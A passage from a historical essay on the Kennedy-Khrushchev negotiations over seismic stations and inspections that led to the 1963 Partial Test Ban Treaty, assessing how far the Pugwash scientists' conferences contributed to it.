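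Khrushchev went further in his letter of 19 December, offering two or three inspections a year in earthquake areas, along with three automatic stations. He presented this as a favour to help Kennedy get a treaty through the Senate. To prevent spying, Soviet crews would fly the inspectors in Soviet aircraft with screened windows, and the inspectors could not carry cameras.

Kennedy was delighted that Khrushchev had accepted inspections. In his reply of 28 December he agreed to reasonable precautions and promised not to let inspections be used for other intelligence purposes. But he repeated the figure of eight to ten inspections, asked for inspections outside earthquake areas too, and wanted more stations in better places. On 7 January Khrushchev accepted inspections outside earthquake areas and agreed to move two of the stations, but did not change his numbers. He also agreed to talks with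 Foster, as Kennedy had suggested.

### Ten meetings in January

Foster met Tsarapkin and Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet representative at the United Nations, ten times between 14 and 31 January 1963. According to the State Department, the talks began in New York, moved to Washington for four meetings and ended in New York. British representatives joined after the fourth meeting.

The negotiators made progress on equipment. The Soviet side listed 73 of its permanent seismic stations and the Americans 76 of theirs. The West agreed that each country could run its own stations without international supervision, as long as it sent the data to an international centre. This was a large concession, because Western governments had once insisted on international staff at every post.

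The Americans suggested ten sites in the United States and ten areas in the Soviet Union for the automatic stations. The Soviet side accepted one of the U.S. sites and asked for two others, which the Americans allowed. By the end, the two sides had agreed on three sites in each country and exchanged measurements of the background noise there. The United States said seven stations in the Soviet Union might be enough, but the Soviet side would not go beyond three.

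The talks on inspections went worse. The Americans proposed rules for choosing which events to inspect, the size of the search area and the teams' equipment, and hinted that good rules might let them accept slightly fewer than eight inspections. The Soviet side would not discuss any of this until the West accepted the Soviet quota of two or three. This disagreement was serious in itself, because a quota is of little use if the host can keep inspectors away from the right place.

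Kennedy postponed American underground tests on 26 January to help the talks. Fedorenko ended the talks five days later, saying his government would continue negotiating in Geneva. American officials thought the Soviet Union still wanted a treaty and was hoping other countries would put pressure on the West. The United States resumed underground testing on 8 February.

### The last Western offer

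In Geneva in the week of 18 February, Foster told Kuznetsov that the United States would accept seven inspections. Among Kennedy's advisers, McNamara was reportedly still willing to accept six, and Wiesner thought five were enough. On 1 April the United States and Britain set out their position in a memorandum. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) summarises it as seven automatic stations and seven inspections a year.

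The memorandum also replaced neutral inspection with inspection by the other side. The United States would choose which Soviet events to inspect and supply the team's leader and more than half of its technical staff, and the Soviet Union would have the same rights in the West. A government would have 60 days to request an inspection. The team could search at most 500 square kilometres and would normally have six weeks to finish. Opportunities for spying would have been quite limited, because seven such searches a year would cover less than 0.02 percent of the Soviet Union, and the host could choose the flight routes and send as many of its own people as there were inspectors.

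| Stage | Soviet offer: stations | Soviet offer: inspections a year | Western request: stations | Western request: inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters of September and October 1962 | 2–3 automatic, others near the borders | none offered | many more than 2–3 automatic | "a modest number" |
| 7 November, according to Dean | 2–3 automatic | 2–3, by invitation | 8–10 staffed | 8–10 |
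| Letters of December | 3 automatic | 2–3, in earthquake areas | several automatic near Kamchatka and several near Tashkent | 8–10 |
| Talks of January 1963 | 3 automatic | 2–3 | 10 automatic, then 7 | 8–10 |
| Memorandum of 1 April | 3 automatic | 2–3 | 7 automatic | 7 |

Soviet delegates refused to comment on the details, and neither side changed its position again. Khrushchev later said that he could not ask his colleagues for another concession after assuring them that the first would be enough. Kennedy had little room to compromise either. In May, Senator Joseph Clark's staff found that at most 57 senators would support a treaty with seven inspections, ten short of the two-thirds needed. A treaty with three would have had even less support.

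### Moscow, July 1963

In late April Khrushchev warned that he might withdraw his offer of inspections, and on 14 June he told a Pravda correspondent that he would not allow any. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency dates the withdrawal to after the treaty, but Khrushchev had effectively withdrawn the offer before the Moscow talks began.

On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev said that he would sign a treaty covering the atmosphere, outer space and water. This time he did not ask for a moratorium on underground tests, which he had called essential nine months earlier. He claimed that he had made the same offer before and that it had failed because the West demanded inspections. Jacobson and Stein found no such offer in the record of the negotiations. His secret letter of September 1962 did offer a ban in the three environments, but it also required the moratorium, and Kennedy refused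 the offer for that reason.

The talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to the Soviet Union, led the American delegation, and Lord Hailsham, the minister of science, led the British one. Their instructions still gave priority to a comprehensive ban. The Americans had brought a seismologist, Frank Press, but his hosts told him that every Soviet seismologist was out of town or busy. Penney attended as a British scientific adviser. After a few days the Western delegates gave up on a comprehensive ban, along with the automatic stations and inspections.

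Khrushchev had presented a short draft of his own, but the negotiators worked from the Western partial draft of 27 August 1962. They made a few changes:

- The Western draft would have allowed some nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. The Soviet side refused, so the treaty bans any nuclear explosion in the three environments.
- A party may withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject endanger its supreme interests. The 1962 draft had a longer procedure that included a conference of all the parties.
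- Three governments, instead of one, keep the official documents of states that join. This allowed a state to join through a government that recognised it.

The treaty has no time limit and sets up no body to monitor compliance. It permits underground explosions as long as their debris stays within the testing country's borders. The Soviet delegates also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but settled for a promise of further discussion. On 26 July, the day after the negotiators initialled the treaty, Khrushchev (1963), in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, was still urging Kennedy to agree to such a pact.

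They had also argued about the title. The Soviet delegates wanted to call it a "Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests", although Khrushchev had warned in September that a partial ban would give the public the impression that all tests were banned. They agreed only reluctantly to add the words "in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space, and Under Water".

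## How much the talks contributed to the 1963 treaty

Pugwash may have contributed to the treaty in at least four ways. Its scientists may have given the governments an idea to bargain over, moved the Soviet position on stations and inspections, or made the treaty possible. Their meetings may also have helped indirectly by building contacts and understanding. Most tributes to Pugwash do not distinguish between these claims, although the evidence is much better for some than for others.

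### Who gave Pugwash the credit

In *On Albert Einstein* (1966), the physicist Robert Oppenheimer said that Pugwash "had an essential part to play" in the treaty and that he knew this to be true, but he did not say how he knew. He was lecturing in Paris in December 1965 and gave the treaty as an example of Einstein's influence on politics. Oppenheimer had lost his security clearance in 1954 and took no part in the negotiations, though he knew many of the scientists who advised on them.

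In September 1972 the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet Pugwash group, drafted a report for the Academy of Sciences on the first 15 years of Pugwash. It claimed that governments had examined several Pugwash proposals and used them in working out treaties (quoted in Evangelista, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, 2023). Millionshchikov listed six such agreements, including the 1963 treaty. But he was trying to justify continued government support, as Evangelista points out in the introduction to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of new research on Pugwash. Soviet participants had been trying to justify that support for years. After the 1960 Moscow conference, they assured the Communist Party that they had kept to its line.

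Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which the historian John Krige calls the standard work, drew on the archives of the academy, the party's Central Committee and the Soviet Foreign Ministry. In his 2023 lecture, Evangelista argued that respect for scientists gave them privileged access to the Soviet leadership, while American scientists had to compete with other groups for a hearing. Such access would help explain how an idea raised at a London hotel reached Khrushchev within three weeks. He counts restraints on nuclear testing among the successes or partial successes of a large movement that also included physicians and Greenpeace. He gives other reasons for Soviet-American cooperation, such as the cost of the arms race and Soviet memories of the Second World War.

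The historian Paul Rubinson surveyed this scholarship in *Pugwash literature review* (2019), written for the Urban Institute, an American research organisation. Open Philanthropy, which funded the review, thought it made "a fairly strong case" that Pugwash had a strong claim to political influence. Open Philanthropy reported that the historians particularly associated Pugwash with the 1963 treaty and the 1972 treaty on missile defences. For both treaties, the review cites people highly involved in the negotiations who directly credited the conferences. Their testimony is better evidence than Oppenheimer's tribute. Still, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that a literature review is not a case study and that it had not examined a detailed case for Pugwash's impact.

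The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* later summarised the same review as finding relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played "a key role in enabling" the treaty, which is a stronger claim than "influence".

Several of the most favourable judgements come from people close to Pugwash. British Pugwash writes that the 1962 meeting influenced the signing, which it mistakenly dates to October 1963, the month the treaty came into force. Underwood's biography *Joseph Rotblat* (2009) calls Pugwash "instrumental" and gives Rotblat much of the credit. Lodovica Clavarino notes in the 2019 forum that Rotblat also wrote many of the histories on which later authors rely.

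Those histories had a practical purpose. According to *Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, the Continuing Committee decided in June 1960 to have a "true history" written. It wanted to correct the impression that Eaton had founded the movement, because his reputation was making it hard to raise money from American foundations. The official count of 22 scientists at the first meeting included a professor of law but left out Eric Burhop, a left-leaning Australian physicist who had attended, to make the meeting look more politically moderate. This is a good reason to look for evidence from outside Pugwash, though it doesn't show that the leaders exaggerated their part in the treaty.

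### An idea to bargain over

The evidence for this claim is strong and comes mostly from the governments' own files. The leaders' letters, Kennedy's tapes and the record of the January 1963 talks all deal with the sealed stations.

The governments could have proposed seismic stations without Pugwash, since the idea was already at least three years old, but neither had made it a central part of its offer. The London conference therefore probably explains why the leaders began discussing the stations in their letters when they did.

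It is harder to say what the governments gained. They spent much of the winter discussing the number and location of stations for a comprehensive treaty they never signed. The proposal may have kept them talking after the missile crisis, but they would probably have continued without it, because both leaders had said as the crisis ended that they wanted to.

### The Soviet position on stations and inspections

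The best evidence that Pugwash changed a government's position is that Khrushchev cited the scientists' agreement when he offered automatic seismic stations. Ten months earlier, his government had insisted on national means of detection alone.

The change was small, however, since two or three boxes were far less than the network of control posts that Soviet experts had accepted in 1958. Khrushchev also hoped the boxes would make inspections unnecessary. If he wanted to look flexible without admitting inspectors, he had good reason to adopt the idea whether or not the scientists had persuaded him of its merits.

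The case for Pugwash is weaker on inspections, because Khrushchev's offer of December 1962 only returned to an old Soviet position. The timing also counts against it. The London statement allowed for a few inspections, but Khrushchev's letter three weeks later offered none. If the statement had persuaded him that some were necessary, he should have offered them in that letter.

The missile crisis and the Soviet conversations with Dean and Wiesner both came between the two letters, and either could explain the new offer. Pugwash may have helped indirectly, because Wiesner knew Fedorov from its meetings. This suggests the contacts were valuable, but it has little to do with the London statement.

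### Whether the treaty depended on Pugwash

Pugwash made the treaty possible only if, without it, the three governments would have signed no treaty or signed one much later. That is difficult to show, because the treaty did not depend on sealed stations and the negotiators worked from a draft written before the London statement.

The main question is why Khrushchev accepted in July 1963 a kind of treaty he had rejected the previous August. The long argument over boxes and inspections may have convinced him that he could not get a comprehensive ban on acceptable terms. If so, Pugwash contributed to the treaty through the failure of its own plan, which is not the contribution its admirers claim for it. The participants regarded the work as unfinished. According to the newsletter that Pugwash (1963) published that October, the first conference after the treaty had a working group on the partial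 ban, "the Problems of Detection, and the Next Steps".

Concern about fallout explains well what the treaty covers. In March 1954 debris from an American hydrogen bomb test fell on a Japanese fishing boat, making the whole crew ill and killing one man. In the 2019 forum, Krige notes that even the State Department's short history of the treaty connects the treaty's origins with public attention to fallout. A ban on tests in the open air removed most of the danger and let the governments continue testing underground. But by 1963 people had worried about fallout for nine years, so their concern does not explain why the treaty came that year.

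Krige also suggests that historians ask whether Pugwash's own emphasis on fallout affected the treaty. This might be a better argument for its influence than the boxes, because it concerns the tests that the governments actually banned. So far this is only a suggestion for research, and many others were campaigning against fallout with far more publicity. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, the physicist von Hippel (2025) gives the 1963 treaty as his first example of a general rule that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. If he is right, Pugwash, whose participants met in private, depended on public protesters. In Peace Magazine's *The impact of Pugwash*, a speaker makes a similar contrast between Pugwash, which tried to work through official negotiators, and the later American campaigner Randall Forsberg.

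The missile crisis gave both leaders a strong reason to reduce the danger of war. It cannot be the whole explanation either, since the negotiations were stuck again by February 1963. Several events that spring were closer in time to Khrushchev's decision:

- Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote to Kennedy in March urging a new effort. In April the two sent Khrushchev a joint letter offering to send senior envoys to Moscow, which led directly to the July talks.
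- Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor and peace campaigner, had visited Khrushchev in December 1962 and went back in April with a message from Kennedy, who wanted Khrushchev to believe that the quarrel over inspections was an honest misunderstanding. Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a conciliatory speech. Pietrobon (2016), in *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy in the breakthrough*, makes the case for his importance ("Track II" means unofficial diplomacy).
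- On 10 June Kennedy gave that speech at American University in Washington. He announced the Moscow talks and said that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. Khrushchev later praised the speech to Harriman.

Khrushchev had agreed to receive the envoys before Kennedy gave his speech, so the speech cannot have produced the talks, though it may well have affected what Khrushchev was willing to sign. Khrushchev also had his own reason to want an agreement with the West, since his quarrel with China was becoming public that summer.

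American politics also favoured a partial treaty. In July 1962, before the London conference, Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Kennedy's other senior advisers that he worried about how an end to underground testing would affect the weapons laboratories. On 14 June 1963 General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the comprehensive draft would allow Soviet cheating, and suggested that the chiefs might accept a ban on atmospheric tests alone. So Kennedy would have had serious trouble getting a comprehensive treaty through the Senate even if Khrushchev had accepted seven inspections. The boxes did nothing to bring about the partial treaty, which avoided most of that trouble.

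Macmillan, Cousins and Kennedy thus have a better claim than the London scientists to have affected the last stage. Nobody can measure exactly how much each man contributed, and their contributions partly depended on one another. Cousins was a private citizen, so his role supports the general idea that unofficial contacts can help governments, but he was not acting for Pugwash.

### Contacts and understanding

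Wiesner is the most important witness. He wrote in 1987 that he had developed good relationships with Soviet scientists at Pugwash meetings, and that these contacts were "very important to me in my effort to achieve a nuclear test-ban". Unlike Oppenheimer, he was describing his own work in the White House.

Wiesner's record supports some of this. After the second Pugwash conference, in 1958, he told President Eisenhower's science advisers that a test ban would not endanger American security. After the Moscow conference of 1960, he reported to the State Department that the Soviet side was willing to work with Kennedy on a ban. He pressed constantly for a ban under Kennedy. In July 1962 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote to Kennedy that he and Wiesner had kept the president's choices open through "a good deal of in-fighting".

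But Wiesner was arguing for a comprehensive ban. When other advisers preferred that July to start with a ban on atmospheric tests, he asked why they should not try for a total ban. He may have helped keep a test ban under discussion until a partial treaty became possible, which would be a real contribution. It is much less clear how much of this he owed to Pugwash. He was an expert with strong views, and might have argued for a ban just as hard if he had never met a Soviet scientist.

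Contacts could also mislead. Nine months after the Moscow conference, the Soviet Union resumed testing. During the Senate hearings of 1963, conservative senators accused the Soviet scientists of lying to Wiesner in Moscow. The scientists may not have known what their government was planning, but if so, their goodwill was a poor guide to Soviet policy.

The meetings did not steadily bring East and West closer. Kraft (2020), in *Confronting the German Problem*, finds that from 1963 the conferences issued increasingly sharp criticism of the Western alliance over Central Europe, which caused serious tensions within Pugwash.

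*Dialogue Across Divides* (Christiansen and Simonen, 2025) takes a cautiously favourable view. It describes the organisation's impact on world politics as modest but says its meetings and private communications helped to lay the groundwork for the 1963 treaty. That is plausible, though the book is mainly about the twenty-first century and mentions the treaty only in a list. Christiansen and Simonen are also sympathetic observers, who began the project after an Italian Pugwash meeting, and a former secretary general of Pugwash wrote the afterword.

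This kind of influence is plausible but hard to test. Officials seldom write down that they trusted a proposal because they had spent time informally with the person who made it. Wiesner's testimony is therefore valuable, but it supports a claim about one adviser's work and does not show that the treaty depended on it.

### Whether the London statement did harm

The statement may have raised false hopes in Khrushchev, whose disappointment then hardened the Soviet position and made a comprehensive ban harder to reach. He took the statement as a sign that the two sides' scientists agreed, and it may have encouraged him to expect that Kennedy would accept the few inspections Khrushchev later offered. Cousins reported that Khrushchev complained in April 1963 that the Americans had made him look foolish and said it would not happen again.

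Khrushchev had reason to be confused. Soviet scientists went to Pugwash with the party's approval, so he could easily have assumed, wrongly, that the Americans also had some official backing.

The statement deserves little of the blame, though. It gave no number of inspections, and Kennedy's October letter should have corrected any idea that the United States had accepted the plan. Dean's talks with Kuznetsov should have done the same, if Dean's account is accurate.

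Conversations with officials probably did more damage. In January 1962, Wiesner had urged Kennedy in a private memorandum to reduce the American demand to three inspections. The memorandum makes the Soviet account of his conversation with Fedorov nine months later more believable, though it does not prove that he told Fedorov the same thing. Khrushchev was also not entirely wrong about American opinion, since at least one of Kennedy's close advisers had been willing to accept his number, but he was wrong about what Kennedy would accept.

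Khrushchev may also have exaggerated his grievance to put pressure on Kennedy. Even without the misunderstanding, the two governments would still have had to agree on how inspections would work, and Kennedy would have had to win support for a treaty from the Joint Chiefs and the Senate. At most, the London statement added to confusion that officials on both sides had several chances to clear up.

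### Gaps in the record

Rubinson argues that Pugwash's influence is hard to judge because the meetings were private, the organisation was complicated, and it has no institutional archive. Kraft and Sachse warned that historians only partly understand how Pugwash worked across borders and know even less about its internal dynamics.

Recent research has not focused on the treaty. The studies that Kraft and colleagues published in 2018 extend beyond the two superpowers to countries such as Japan, China and West Germany. Reviewing them in the 2019 forum, Clavarino thought Pugwash's impact on governments was probably the hardest question, and that the contributors had perhaps been wise not to address it fully.

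The surviving evidence is also lopsided. Historians can follow the American discussion almost day by day through Kennedy's tapes and his advisers' memoranda. Much of the Soviet evidence about Pugwash consists of reports by scientists who needed to convince the party that the meetings were useful. Yet the strongest claims for Pugwash's influence are about Soviet decisions. To test them properly, historians would need to know who briefed Khrushchev in the three weeks after the London conference, and what he told the Council of Ministers before he offered inspections in December.
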